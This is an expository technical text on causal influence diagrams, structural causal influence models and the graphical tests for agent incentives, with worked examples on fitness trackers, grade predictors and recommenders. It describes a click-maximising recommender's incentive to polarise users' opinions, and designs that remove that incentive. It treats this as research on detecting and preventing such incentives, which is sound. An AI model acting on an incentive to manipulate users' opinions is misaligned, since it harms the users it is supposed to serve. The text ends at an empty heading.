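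The tracker raises the same difficulty. The diagram implies that if someone made the wearer active, the count would be high with probability 0.8. That may be true of walking, but a swimmer who leaves the tracker in a locker is active and has a low count. The 0.8 holds only for the mixture of activities that produced the data. Heckerman and Shachter would ask which action would make the wearer active, and Pearl's answer about obesity suggests splitting "activity" into several variables. In practice, both approaches lead to a more detailed diagram.

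This problem affects the graphical tests less than the numbers, because the tests need only the arrows. Walking and swimming both change how many calories the wearer needs, so the arrow from activity to utility is right in either case. The 2019 paper argues that the extra work should be modest because people already think in causal terms when they draw such diagrams. This is plausible for a tracker, but less so for a node like "state of the world" in the question-answering example, which lumps together everything the answer might affect. A path from that node to the reward shows that some change to the world would help the system, but identifying which change requires a more detailed diagram.

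### Limits of the 2019 version

The most basic limitation that Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg acknowledge is that somebody must already know the graph. They give no procedure for finding it, and suggest repeating the analysis on several candidate graphs when the right one is uncertain. This is feasible because the tests are quick, but it helps only if the right graph is among the candidates.

The definitions also assume a perfectly rational agent. Both kinds of incentive are defined by comparing the best available policies, but a poorly trained system may ignore information that would help it. The stated justification is that increasingly intelligent systems approach rational behaviour in the limit. The agent must also reason about its decisions as causal decision theory recommends.

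Even a rational agent can be wrong about its environment, and its incentives then depend on its beliefs as well as the facts. The node $\Theta$ can represent an uncertain agent but not a confidently mistaken one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* addresses a related gap by drawing the causal structure that a learning algorithm in effect optimises, which can differ from the structure that produces its data.

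Influence diagrams are also a poor fit for problems in which one event determines how later events are connected. This problem arises in the paper's treatment of question-answering systems. Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies by tossing a coin after each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is always zero. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was correct. The system can therefore influence the world only when it gains nothing by doing so.

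The paper needs two diagrams to show this. The one for heads has no arrows into the reward, and the one for tails has no arrow from the answer to the world. A single diagram with the coin as a chance node would need all of these arrows, because each is active for one result of the toss. The graphical test would then find a path from the world to the reward, and the world would descend from the answer, just as if there were no coin. Decision trees can represent the two cases separately because they have a branch for every outcome, but they become very large as variables are added.

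## The structural version of 2020 and 2021

In the 2019 definition, each chance node has a table of probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. One can use these tables to calculate how well a policy does on average, before or after an intervention. But some questions about incentives concern a single person in two different situations, such as whether an applicant would have received the same predicted grade if they had been of another race, or how many posts a user would have clicked on if the posts had not changed their opinions. The tables are not enough to answer these questions because they give frequencies across many people and leave out what makes one person differ from another.

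A January 2020 preprint by Carey and colleagues therefore replaced the tables with functions and noise variables, as in a structural causal model. It used these to define response incentives, which concern the variables that an optimal decision reacts to, and control incentives, which concern the variables through which a decision affects utility. Everitt and colleagues merged the preprint with the 2019 paper and published the result in the AAAI conference proceedings in May 2021. They renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives" and relabelled the observation and intervention incentives of 2019 "value of information" and "value of control", terms decision analysts already used.

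Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form already had deterministic functions, but only for variables that a decision affects. Response incentives concern variables that affect the decision, so Everitt and colleagues needed functions for those too.

### The 2021 definition

In the 2021 paper, a causal influence diagram is just a graph, with no probabilities attached. It is a directed acyclic graph $\mathcal{G}$ whose nodes $\mathbf{V}$ split into structure nodes $\mathbf{X}$ (a new name for chance nodes), decision nodes $\mathbf{D}$ and utility nodes $\mathbf{U}$. Utility nodes have no children.

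The model that goes with the graph is a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). It is a tuple $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$ with these parts:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is a causal influence diagram in which every variable has finitely many possible values. The values of utility nodes are real numbers.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of exogenous variables, which represent noise. There is one for each node of the diagram, including the decisions, and each has finitely many possible values.
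- $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function $f^V$ for every node $V$ except the decisions. It determines the value of $V$ from the values of its parents and its noise variable $\mathcal{E}^V$.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise variables, under which they are mutually independent.

Because the noise variables are independent, a modeller cannot leave a common cause out of the diagram. In the example of the doctor's recommendation, a gene affects both whether patients take the treatment and how well it works on them, so a SCIM has to include the gene as a structure node. If the doctor cannot test for the gene, the diagram has no information link from the gene to the recommendation.

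The functions in $\mathbf{F}$ cover everything but the decisions, and the agent supplies the rest. For a single decision $D$, a policy is a function

$$\pi : \mathrm{dom}(\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{\mathcal{E}^D\}) \to \mathrm{dom}(D),$$

where $\mathrm{dom}$ stands for the set of possible values. It takes what the agent observes, together with the decision's own noise variable, and returns a choice. Adding $\pi$ to the other functions turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi = \langle \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{V}, \mathbf{F} \cup \{\pi\}, P \rangle$. Interventions and counterfactuals then have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of $\mathcal{U}$, the sum of the utility nodes.

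The noise variable $\mathcal{E}^D$ lets the agent randomise, but its distribution limits which probabilities the agent can use. If it is a fair coin flip, the agent can choose an option half the time but not a third of the time. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, notes that a continuous noise variable would allow any randomised policy but make the mathematics more difficult. With one agent and one decision, the limit does not reduce the agent's best achievable expected utility, since some deterministic policy is always optimal, but randomised decision rules matter in games between several agents.

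The table lists the main changes since 2019.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | CID graph | CID |
| Model | CID model | SCIM |
| Variables of the environment | Chance nodes | Structure nodes |
| How a node depends on its parents | Conditional distribution | Function with an independent noise variable |
| Policy | Conditional distribution for each decision | Function of the decision's parents and its noise variable |
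| Utility nodes | Can have children | Have no children |
| Incentive concepts | Observation and intervention incentives | Value of information, value of control, response incentives, instrumental control incentives |

Utility nodes cannot have children, so they serve only as scores. The definition allows several decisions, but the 2021 theorems assume only one. Everitt and colleagues consider one decision enough to model supervised learning, where a system makes predictions from examples, and the choice of a whole policy in reinforcement learning.

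Carey's thesis later reversed the order of the definitions, starting with the functions and deriving the graph from them. Each node gets an arrow from every variable that its function depends on. A decision has no function to derive arrows from, so the model also needs a list of the variables that can be observed at each decision.

In all these versions, every arrow must be causal. An appendix to the 2021 paper shows why by comparing a diagram that has an arrow from $X$ to $U$ with one that omits it, even though $X$ affects $U$. Suppose, for instance, that $X$ copies the decision $D$ and $U$ copies $X$. A diagram in which $U$ copies $D$ directly gives the same joint distribution under every policy and passes Heckerman and Shachter's test for a causal influence diagram. But a reader would conclude from it that the agent gains nothing through $X$, when all of its gain comes through $X$.

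### Nested counterfactuals

The algorithm that recommends posts provides a small example of a SCIM. Let $D$ be 1 if it shows a user polarising posts and 0 if it shows ordinary ones. Let $O$ be 1 if the user then has strong opinions, and let $U$ be the number of clicks. The arrows are $D \to O$, $O \to U$ and $D \to U$. The noise variable $N$ for opinions is 1 with probability 0.2, which represents a user who has strong opinions whatever the posts. The functions are

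$$O = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = 1 \text{ or } N = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad U = 2O + D.$$

Strong opinions therefore add two clicks, and polarising posts add one more whatever the user's opinions. With ordinary posts, one user in five clicks twice, so the expected number of clicks is 0.4. Every user shown polarising posts clicks three times, so $D = 1$ is optimal.

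These totals do not show how much of the gain comes from changing people's opinions. To separate that part, one has to combine the posts from one situation with the opinions from the other, for the same user. Everitt and colleagues do this with a nested counterfactual. Write $O_d$ for the opinion that the user would have if the algorithm showed posts $d$, and $\varepsilon$ for the values of all the noise variables, which stand for everything particular to that user. Then

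$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

The calculation first finds the opinion $o$ that posts $d$ would produce in this user. It then returns to the posts that the policy actually shows, sets the opinion to $o$ by intervention, and counts the clicks. The posts $d$ therefore affect the clicks only through the opinion.

| Posts shown | Opinion | Clicks if $N=0$ | Clicks if $N=1$ | Expected clicks |
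|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As ordinary posts leave it | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Polarising | As polarising posts make it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary | As polarising posts would make it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Polarising | As ordinary posts would leave it | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

The first two rows are ordinary interventions. In the third row, users see ordinary posts but have the opinions that polarising posts would have given them. Four users in five go from no clicks to two, and the fifth had strong opinions anyway. The change of opinion therefore adds 1.6 clicks on average, whichever posts the user sees. This is the difference between the first and third rows, and between the fourth and second. The posts add the remaining click directly.

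### Response incentives

A policy responds to a structure node $X$ if, for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise variables, an intervention on $X$ would change the decision:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for some } x \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. Whether this is desirable depends on the variable. Designers would want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but a university would not want its predictions to respond to an applicant's race.

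The 2021 paper develops the university case. A system predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In the hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade, while gender affects none of these.

The graphical test for response incentives starts by removing every information link that cannot be useful, which gives the paper's "minimal reduction". This removes the link from gender, because gender is d-separated from accuracy given the high school and the prediction, but keeps the link from the high school. The graph allows a response incentive on a variable exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from that variable to the decision. Race has such a path through the high school, but gender has none.

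This result connects directly to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy meets the standard if changing a person's sensitive attribute would not change the probability of any decision about them, given what the system observed and what the attribute actually was. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates the standard if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. In the example, a predictor could be unfair with respect to gender because it can see gender, but some optimal predictor ignores it. Training might not find that predictor. If two predictions are equally good for some applicants, an optimal system could still use gender to choose between them.

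If the system sees an applicant's high school, learning the applicant's race adds nothing, so race has no value of information, yet the system may still have an incentive to be unfair with respect to race. If the high school is hidden, the system can no longer respond to race but would benefit from knowing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school, but warn that another input might also correlate with race and bring back the unfair incentive. The 2020 preprint proposed that a predictor has an unfair incentive only if race has both value of information and a response incentive, a rule under which the original system would not have counted as unfair. The 2021 paper bases its fairness result on response incentives alone.

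### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control considers what an agent would gain if it could choose how a variable behaves, even if its decision has no effect on that variable. The recommendation algorithm would benefit from choosing the opinions that users have before they see any posts, for example. An instrumental control incentive also requires the decision to have an effect. There is one on $X$, in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (the values that the agent observes), if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

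$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0$$

for some alternative decision $d$. In other words, the agent keeps its optimal decision, but $X$ takes the value that $d$ would have given it. If the expected utility changes, part of what the optimal decision achieves depends on its effect on $X$.

In the example, the optimal policy shows polarising posts and gets 3 clicks. If opinions were what they would be after ordinary posts, the same policy would get 1.4 clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

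Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control. This is true of graphs, since any graph that allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable also allows positive value of control for it, but some individual models have the incentive without positive value of control. In the example, polarising posts already give every user strong opinions, so an algorithm that could set opinions directly would still get only 3 clicks. The value of control for opinions is therefore zero, even though the algorithm relies on influencing them.

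A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so the expected difference is zero. If there is one, the incentive arises when every node on the path copies the node before it and all other nodes are zero. The best decision is then 1, which yields a utility of 1, and replacing $X$ with the value it would have had under decision 0 reduces the utility to 0. The test does not require removing useless information links first, because they all lead into the decision and no path from the decision can return to it.

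The paper's fuller diagram of the recommendation problem also includes users' original opinions and the algorithm's model of those opinions. Neither has an instrumental control incentive, because the posts don't affect them. Users' opinions after seeing the posts do have one, and so do the clicks.

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the algorithm's incentive to influence users' opinions by rewarding it for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of users' original preferences. The diagram then has no arrow from influenced opinions to utility. The predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts, which might be possible if the model is trained on posts that users saw individually. Carey's thesis describes a similar objective based on the clicks users would have made if their opinions had not changed. Those clicks can't be observed, but the thesis cites work by Carroll and colleagues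 that infers them from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, under certain assumptions.

In the numerical example, the redesigned utility is $2N + D$, where $N$ is 1 for users who had strong opinions to begin with. Polarising posts now score 1.4 and ordinary ones 0.4. The algorithm no longer has an incentive to change opinions, but it still shows polarising posts because they attract one extra click, and opinions change as much as before. If ordinary posts attracted the extra click instead, so that $U = 2O + 1 - D$, the original algorithm would still choose polarising posts, with 2 clicks against 1.4. The redesigned algorithm would choose ordinary posts, which would score 1.4 against 0.4. Removing the incentive therefore helps only if the harmful choice depended on it. The definition deliberately leaves out side effects, which Carey covers with a separate concept, the impact incentive.

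*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, recommends using incentives to predict behaviour without fully understanding a system's internal workings. But someone still has to decide which part of the system is the agent and what its utility is. Carey illustrates the difficulty with an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A Q-learner is a program that learns to estimate the reward that will follow each choice, and then makes the choice with the highest estimate. If one draws it as an agent that maximises reward, its decision affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on that state. One could instead treat only the part that makes the choice as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the decision, with no path through the next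 state, so the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same program, so any harm it does by changing the world is also the same.

### Dawid's objection

In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid described a model much like the SCIM, called a "functional influence diagram". He gave every variable except the decisions a deterministic function, but did not include utility nodes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge his model as the source and chose their own name because "structural causal model" had become the more common term.

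Dawid did not favour such models, preferring to represent interventions with decision nodes and everything else with ordinary probabilities, without deterministic functions. The objection to these functions is that nobody knows what they are, yet they determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Data and experiments can reveal only the distributions, and different functions can fit the same distributions, as with the two versions of the step counter.

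For an extreme case, let $N$ be a fair coin and compare two functions for a variable $X$ with an arrow from $D$:

$$X = N \qquad \text{and} \qquad X = N \oplus D.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", so the second function copies the coin when $D = 0$ and reverses it when $D = 1$. In both models, $X$ is 1 half the time whatever $D$ is, so no experiment on $D$ and $X$ could distinguish them. Suppose that $D$ was 0 and $X$ was 1. If $D$ had been 1, $X$ would still have been 1 under the first function, but 0 under the second. In general, changing $D$ never changes $X$ in the first model but always does in the second.

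Whether a response incentive exists can depend on the choice of structural functions. Suppose that applicants from strong high schools get high grades, applicants from weak ones get low grades, and half of each of two racial groups attends a strong school. The grade predictor takes the school as input and does best by predicting the matching grade. In the first model, a fair coin alone decides which school a person attends, so nobody's prediction would change if their race were different. In the second, the coin's result is reversed for one group, so a different race would change each person's school and therefore their prediction. Both models produce the same statistics, but only the second has a response incentive on race and an optimal predictor that is counterfactually unfair.

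An instrumental control incentive can also depend on the functions. Let $X$ be which of two topics a user prefers after seeing the posts, and let the algorithm keep a profile $Y$ that copies $X$. The user clicks once if the profile matches their preference and once more if the posts are polarising, so polarising posts are optimal and yield 2 clicks. Now suppose the posts stay polarising but the profile is replaced with the one that ordinary posts would have produced. If $X = N$, the posts do not affect anyone's preference, so the profile still matches and the user still clicks twice. If $X = N \oplus D$, the posts reverse everyone's preference, so the replacement profile is wrong for every user and each clicks only once. The second model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the profile and the first does not, although both have the same distributions under every intervention.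 Surveying users before and after they saw the posts would help to decide between the models, but only assuming that their preferences would otherwise have stayed the same.

The functions do not always matter this much. In the first recommendation example, 1.4 follows from probabilities alone. Ordinary posts lead to weak opinions with probability 0.8 and strong opinions with probability 0.2. Under polarising posts, these opinions yield 1 and 3 clicks respectively, so the expected number is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. Any other functions with the same distributions would give the same result if the noise variables are independent. The profile example is different because the user's preference affects the clicks both through the profile and directly, so the calculation must use the same user's preference in both situations.

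Probabilities that do not determine a counterfactual may still confine it to a narrow range. Carey gives the example of a sprinkler that is on half the time and a lawn that is healthy with probability 0.9 if it is on and 0.1 if it is off. The counterfactual is the probability that a lawn observed to be healthy would be healthy if the sprinkler were on. In one model, 90% of lawns are healthy only with the sprinkler on and 10% only with it off, and the probability is 0.9. In another, 80% are healthy only with the sprinkler on, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are, and the probability is 1. (Carey's figures for the second model are 90%, 5% and 5%, which do not quite reproduce the distributions of the first.) Every other set of functions that fits the probabilities gives an answer between these two.

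Carey accepts that the wider criticism applies to this research. A question is "cross-world" if it combines the results of incompatible interventions, as when a user sees one set of posts but has the opinions that another set would have caused. Answering such a question requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. The assumption that the noise variables are independent is untestable in this way where it relates what would happen to the same person under different interventions.

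### What the graph settles

Dawid's objection has much less force against the tests on the graph, because they can be applied without knowing the functions. The table distinguishes whether a graph allows an incentive at all from whether a particular model with that graph has it.

| Concept | The graph allows it for $X$ if there is | Deciding whether a model has it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path from $X$ to a utility node that the decision affects, given the decision and its other parents | Conditional distributions |
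| Value of control | A directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction | Conditional distributions and causal arrows |
| Response incentive | A directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction | In general, the functions |
| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node | In general, the functions |

Everitt and colleagues prove that each test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive. A designer who removes the last path from race to the prediction therefore rules out a response incentive on race under every possible set of functions. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, so no test that uses only the graph could do better.

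Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove completeness for value of information in 1999, but they showed only that the utility can depend on the observation. Everitt and colleagues point out that the best attainable utility may still be the same without the observation, as with the fitness tracker worn by someone who is active on 90% of days. The 2021 proof instead constructs a model in which the agent does worse without the observation. Two other groups independently proved the same result in 2020.

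For response incentives, such a construction works as follows in a simple case. Let $Z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the agent observe $W = XZ$, and let its utility be $DZ$, where $D$ is its decision. $X$ is normally 1, so the agent sees $Z$ and does best by copying it. Setting $X$ to 0 makes $W$ always 0, so the decision can no longer vary with $Z$ and must change for at least one value of $Z$.

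The tests don't show how strong an incentive is, and an incentive that the graph allows may be absent from the actual environment. Carey leaves open how often this happens. The thesis also suggests that with abundant experimental data, one might calculate counterfactual fairness directly, without the tests. The two models of high schools show that data on race, schools and grades would not be enough for this, however many applicants took part. One would still have to assume something about the functions, whereas removing the path from race to the prediction requires only that the graph is right.

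## Several decisions and sufficient recall

The 2021 theorems assume a single decision, but agents trained by reinforcement learning usually act many times, and they may not remember what they saw or did earlier. If an agent forgets certain information, the best rule for one of its decisions depends on its rule for another. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues extended the test for value of information to graphs with several decisions that meet a condition called solubility or sufficient recall. The condition excludes graphs in which decision rules depend on each other in a circle.

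### Two decisions that cannot see each other

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, $D_1$ and $D_2$. Each is 0 or 1, and the utility $U$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The diagram is $D_1 \to U \leftarrow D_2$, with no information link, so the agent makes each decision without knowing the other. It can still get a utility of 1 by choosing 0 both times.

Now suppose both decision rules are fair coin tosses, so the expected utility is 0.5. When $D_2$ is a coin toss, every rule for $D_1$ matches it half the time, so changing only the rule for $D_1$ gains nothing. The same holds with $D_1$ and $D_2$ swapped. Each rule is therefore a best response to the other, even though their expected utility is only half the maximum.

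In *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Lauritzen and Nilsson distinguish local from global maximum policies. A policy is a local maximum if no change to a single decision rule raises the expected utility, and a global maximum if no change to any number of rules does. Tossing a coin at each decision is a local maximum, but an easy one to escape. If the agent breaks the tie at $D_1$ by always choosing 0, the best response at $D_2$ is also 0. Now suppose that matching on 1 pays 2 and matching on 0 pays only 1. Choosing 0 both times is then a local maximum worth 1, and there is no tie to break because changing either rule alone lowers the expected utility.

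Lauritzen and Nilsson's algorithm improves one decision rule at a time until no single change helps. They try it on the pig breeder who keeps no records. If the breeder treats pigs at random, the expected income is 644 Danish kroner per pig. Treating in the third month only after a positive test raises this to 667, and doing the same in the second month raises it to 690. Never treating in the first month raises it to 727, where the algorithm stops. The algorithm alone could not establish that 727 was the global maximum, so they had to compare all 64 deterministic policies to confirm it. A breeder with perfect memory would get 729, so forgetting costs only 2 kroner per pig.

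### Solubility

The definition of solubility treats the decision rules themselves as variables. Each decision $D_i$ gets an extra parent $\Pi_i$, a chance node whose value stands for the rule that the agent follows at $D_i$. Let $\mathbf{U}(D_i)$ be the utility nodes that descend from $D_i$, which are the only ones it can affect. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order $D_1, \dots, D_n$ such that, for every $i$,

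$$\{\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_{i-1}\} \perp \mathbf{U}(D_i) \mid \{D_i\} \cup \mathbf{Pa}(D_i),$$

where $\perp$ stands for d-separation. In other words, given what the agent sees and does at $D_i$, its earlier decision rules carry no further information about the utilities that $D_i$ can affect. The best rule for $D_i$ is therefore the same whatever the earlier rules were.

Sufficient recall makes it possible to solve the problem backwards. The procedure gives every earlier decision a uniformly random rule, finds the best rule for the last decision, and fixes it, which turns that decision into a chance node. It then repeats these steps for each preceding decision in turn, so a problem with ten decisions becomes ten single-decision problems. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that a rule found in this way is optimal whatever the other rules are. The random rules matter because a deterministic rule can make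 some later observations impossible, and any response to an impossible observation counts as optimal.

Perfect recall, the traditional no-forgetting assumption, is stronger than sufficient recall. It requires an arrow into each decision from every earlier decision and from all of the earlier decision's parents. Any graph with perfect recall is soluble. A path from an earlier policy node $\Pi_j$ must go through $D_j$, then leave either along an arrow out of $D_j$ or backwards to one of $D_j$'s parents. Since $D_j$ and its parents are all parents of the later decision, $D_j$ blocks the path in the first case and the parent blocks it in the second.

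### The relevance graph

Milch and Koller state the condition with a second graph in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008), a manuscript they wrote in 2002. They say that a decision $D$ relies on another decision $D'$ if the rule at $D'$ can affect which rule is optimal at $D$. To test for this, one gives $D'$ a policy node and checks whether that node is d-connected to $\mathbf{U}(D)$, given $D$ and its parents. Hammond and colleagues note that $D$ relies on $D'$ in some model with the given graph if and only if this d-connection holds.

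The relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from $D'$ to $D$ whenever $D$ relies on $D'$. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph for its own decisions has no cycles. (The same graph can also show how different agents' rules depend on each other, which matters for causal games.)

Solubility and sufficient recall are the same condition for a single agent. If a graph is soluble, no decision relies on an earlier one, so every arrow in the relevance graph runs from a later decision to an earlier one, and the arrows cannot form a cycle. Conversely, if the relevance graph has no cycles, the decisions can be listed so that every arrow runs from later to earlier, which is the order that solubility requires. Solubility tests all the earlier policy nodes together, while the relevance graph tests them one at a time. The results agree because a set is d-separated exactly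 when each of its members is, and no path can run through a second policy node, since each policy node touches only one arrow.

In the matching game, each decision relies on the other, so the relevance graph is a cycle of two arrows. Milch and Koller give an example of the problem such a cycle can cause. A movie star picks one of two restaurants, and a week later picks again without remembering the first choice. The star mainly wants to avoid a robot fan on the first night, and so has to be unpredictable, but also gets some utility from picking the same restaurant twice. The star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot does not. Going to the sponsor's restaurant on both nights achieves both aims. But if the star ignores the sponsorship on one night, there is nothing to gain from using it on the other. Anyone who tested the two information links separately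 would therefore wrongly conclude that the star needs neither of them.

### Checking three graphs

The first graph is the matching game with a link added from $D_1$ to $D_2$. The graph is soluble if, in the order $D_1, D_2$, the policy node $\Pi_1$ is d-separated from $U$ given $D_1$ and $D_2$. Every path from $\Pi_1$ enters $D_1$ and leaves along an outgoing arrow, since $D_1$ has no other parents. The agent knows $D_1$ when it chooses $D_2$, so $D_1$ blocks these paths and the graph is soluble. The best rule for $D_2$ is to copy $D_1$, whatever the rule for $D_1$ is.

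In the version where matching on 1 gives utility 2, the agent then chooses 1 at $D_1$ and gets that utility. This result depends on starting from a random rule at $D_1$. If $D_1$ is always 0, then always choosing 0 at $D_2$ is also optimal, because the agent never sees a 1. Those two rules form a local maximum with a utility of only 1. So a soluble graph can still have poor local maxima, but solving backwards from random rules avoids them.

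The second graph is a two-step Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which each state depends only on the previous state and decision. The states are $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, with arrows $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3$, $D_1 \to S_2$ and $D_2 \to S_3$. The utility $U_1$ depends on $S_2$, and the utility $U_2$ depends on $S_3$. The agent sees $S_1$ at the first decision and only $S_2$ at the second, so it forgets both $S_1$ and $D_1$.

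Only $U_2$ descends from $D_2$, so $\Pi_1$ has to be d-separated from $U_2$ given $S_2$ and $D_2$. There are two routes to check:

- $\Pi_1 \to D_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to U_2$. The agent sees $S_2$, which is in the middle of a chain, so the path is blocked.
- $\Pi_1 \to D_1 \leftarrow S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to U_2$. Here $D_1$ is a collider, and seeing its descendant $S_2$ opens the path at that point. But $S_2$ is also in the middle of a chain further along, and blocks the path there.

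Paths that continue from $S_2$ to $D_2$ are also blocked at $S_2$. The graph is therefore soluble, although the agent lacks perfect recall. The forgotten information does not matter because the past can affect $U_2$ only through the current state.

The third graph adds an arrow from $S_1$ to $U_2$, so the final utility also depends on the first state. This creates the path $\Pi_1 \to D_1 \leftarrow S_1 \to U_2$. Seeing $S_2$ still opens the collider at $D_1$, and the agent no longer sees $S_1$, so nothing blocks the path. The path $\Pi_2 \to D_2 \to S_3 \to U_2$ is open given $S_1$ and $D_1$, so the opposite order fails too and the graph is not soluble.

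For example, let $S_1$ be a fair coin, let $S_2$ copy $D_1$ and $S_3$ copy $D_2$, and let $U_2$ be 1 if $S_3$ equals $S_1$ and 0 otherwise, with $U_1$ always 0. The agent gets an expected utility of 1 if it copies $S_1$ at $D_1$ and $S_2$ at $D_2$, or if it reverses both. If it ignores what it sees at both decisions, it gets 0.5, and changing the rule at only one decision doesn't help. The best rule at $D_2$ depends on the rule at $D_1$, because $S_2$ is useful only if the agent knows how it relates to the coin. Adding a link from $S_1$ to $D_2$ makes the graph soluble again, without requiring the agent to remember $D_1$.

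The pig breeder's diagram also lacks sufficient recall. Each treatment affects the pig's later health, which the breeder never sees directly, and a single unreliable test does not block the path from one month's treatment to the final price, so Lauritzen and Nilsson had to compare policies to be sure of their answer.

### Value of information with several decisions

With several decisions, value of information is still found by comparing the best expected utility with and without the link $X \to D$. In each case, the agent can choose new rules for all its decisions, not just for $D$.

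In the graphical test, a link from $X$ to $D$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}(D) \mid \{D\} \cup \mathbf{Pa}(D) \setminus \{X\},$$

which is the condition that rules out value of information when there is only one decision. With several, removing one such link can make another nonrequisite, so the test repeats until none are left.

For example, suppose a traveller reads a weather forecast and writes a note, then later sees both the note and the actual weather before picking a holiday. The traveller can see the weather and does not need the note, so the test removes the link from the note to the choice of holiday. The note then affects no utility, so the test also removes the link from the forecast to the note. Before the first removal, that link looked useful because the forecast is informative about the weather and the note could influence the holiday. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove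 that the final graph does not depend on the order of removal.

The 2022 theorem applies to any soluble graph with a link from a chance node $X$ to a decision $D$. $X$ has positive value of information for $D$ in some model with that graph if and only if the test keeps the link. Lauritzen and Nilsson had already shown that the links the test removes never have positive value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, making this the first complete test for several decisions. The test also applies to a variable that the agent does not observe, if the link is added first and the graph remains soluble. Van Merwijk and colleagues left value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives to future work.

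The theorem does not cover links from past decisions. In the matching game with the added link, $D_1$ directly affects $U$, so the test does not remove the link from $D_1$ to $D_2$. But the link does not raise the utility the agent can achieve, because the agent can choose 0 both times and get a utility of 1 without it. Its only benefit is that the best policy can be found one decision rule at a time.

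Remembering a decision can be valuable even in a soluble graph. Suppose only $D_1$ can depend on a fair coin. The agent gets one point if $D_1$ matches the coin and another if $D_2$ matches $D_1$. With a link from $D_1$ to $D_2$, it can always get both points. Without the link, it can average at most 1.5 points, for example by copying the coin at $D_1$ and choosing 0 at $D_2$. The link passes the test in both examples, so the test can't be used to distinguish a useful memory of a decision from a useless one.

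### How the proof works

The proof of completeness for a single decision uses a model in which the agent earns utility by matching a hidden bit that it can work out only by using $X$. This construction can fail when there is a second decision. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin that the agent sees at both decisions, and $D_1$ sets a variable $V$ that the agent sees at $D_2$. If the agent earns utility when $D_2$ matches $X$, it can copy $X$ at $D_2$ and has no use for $X$ at $D_1$.

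Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by giving $D_2$ a task of its own. A hidden variable $Q$ consists of two random bits, in positions 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the bit in position $V$. At $D_2$, it has to name a position and say which bit is there. It gets one point if the bit is correct and another if the position equals $X$. The agent can be sure only of the bit in position $V$, so it can be certain of both points only if $V$ equals $X$, which requires seeing $X$ at $D_1$.

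With the link from $X$ to $D_1$, the best total is 2. Without it, the agent must choose $V$ without knowing $X$. Half the time $V$ equals $X$ and the agent gets 2. Otherwise, it does best to name position $X$ and guess the bit, which yields 1.5 on average. The best expected total without the link is 1.75, so the value of information is 0.25.

In a general graph, each task needs a set of paths, which the paper calls a system. One path carries the decision's effect to a utility node, and another connects $X$ to the same node. If the second path contains colliders, further paths bring their values to the decision. Whenever a path in one system runs through another decision, that decision gets a system too. The systems form a tree, with the original link at its root.

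Two systems may share nodes, so one task could reveal the answer to another. The proof therefore copies nodes and deletes unneeded arrows until the systems are separate. It then shows that a model on the new graph can be converted into a model on the original graph in which the link is still valuable. The last step works backwards from the last decision. Because the graph is soluble, the best rule for that decision does not depend on the earlier rules, so the agent has to carry out that decision's task. Given this, the agent also has to carry out the previous decision's task, and so on back to $D$, where it has to use $X$.

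### Graphs that are not soluble

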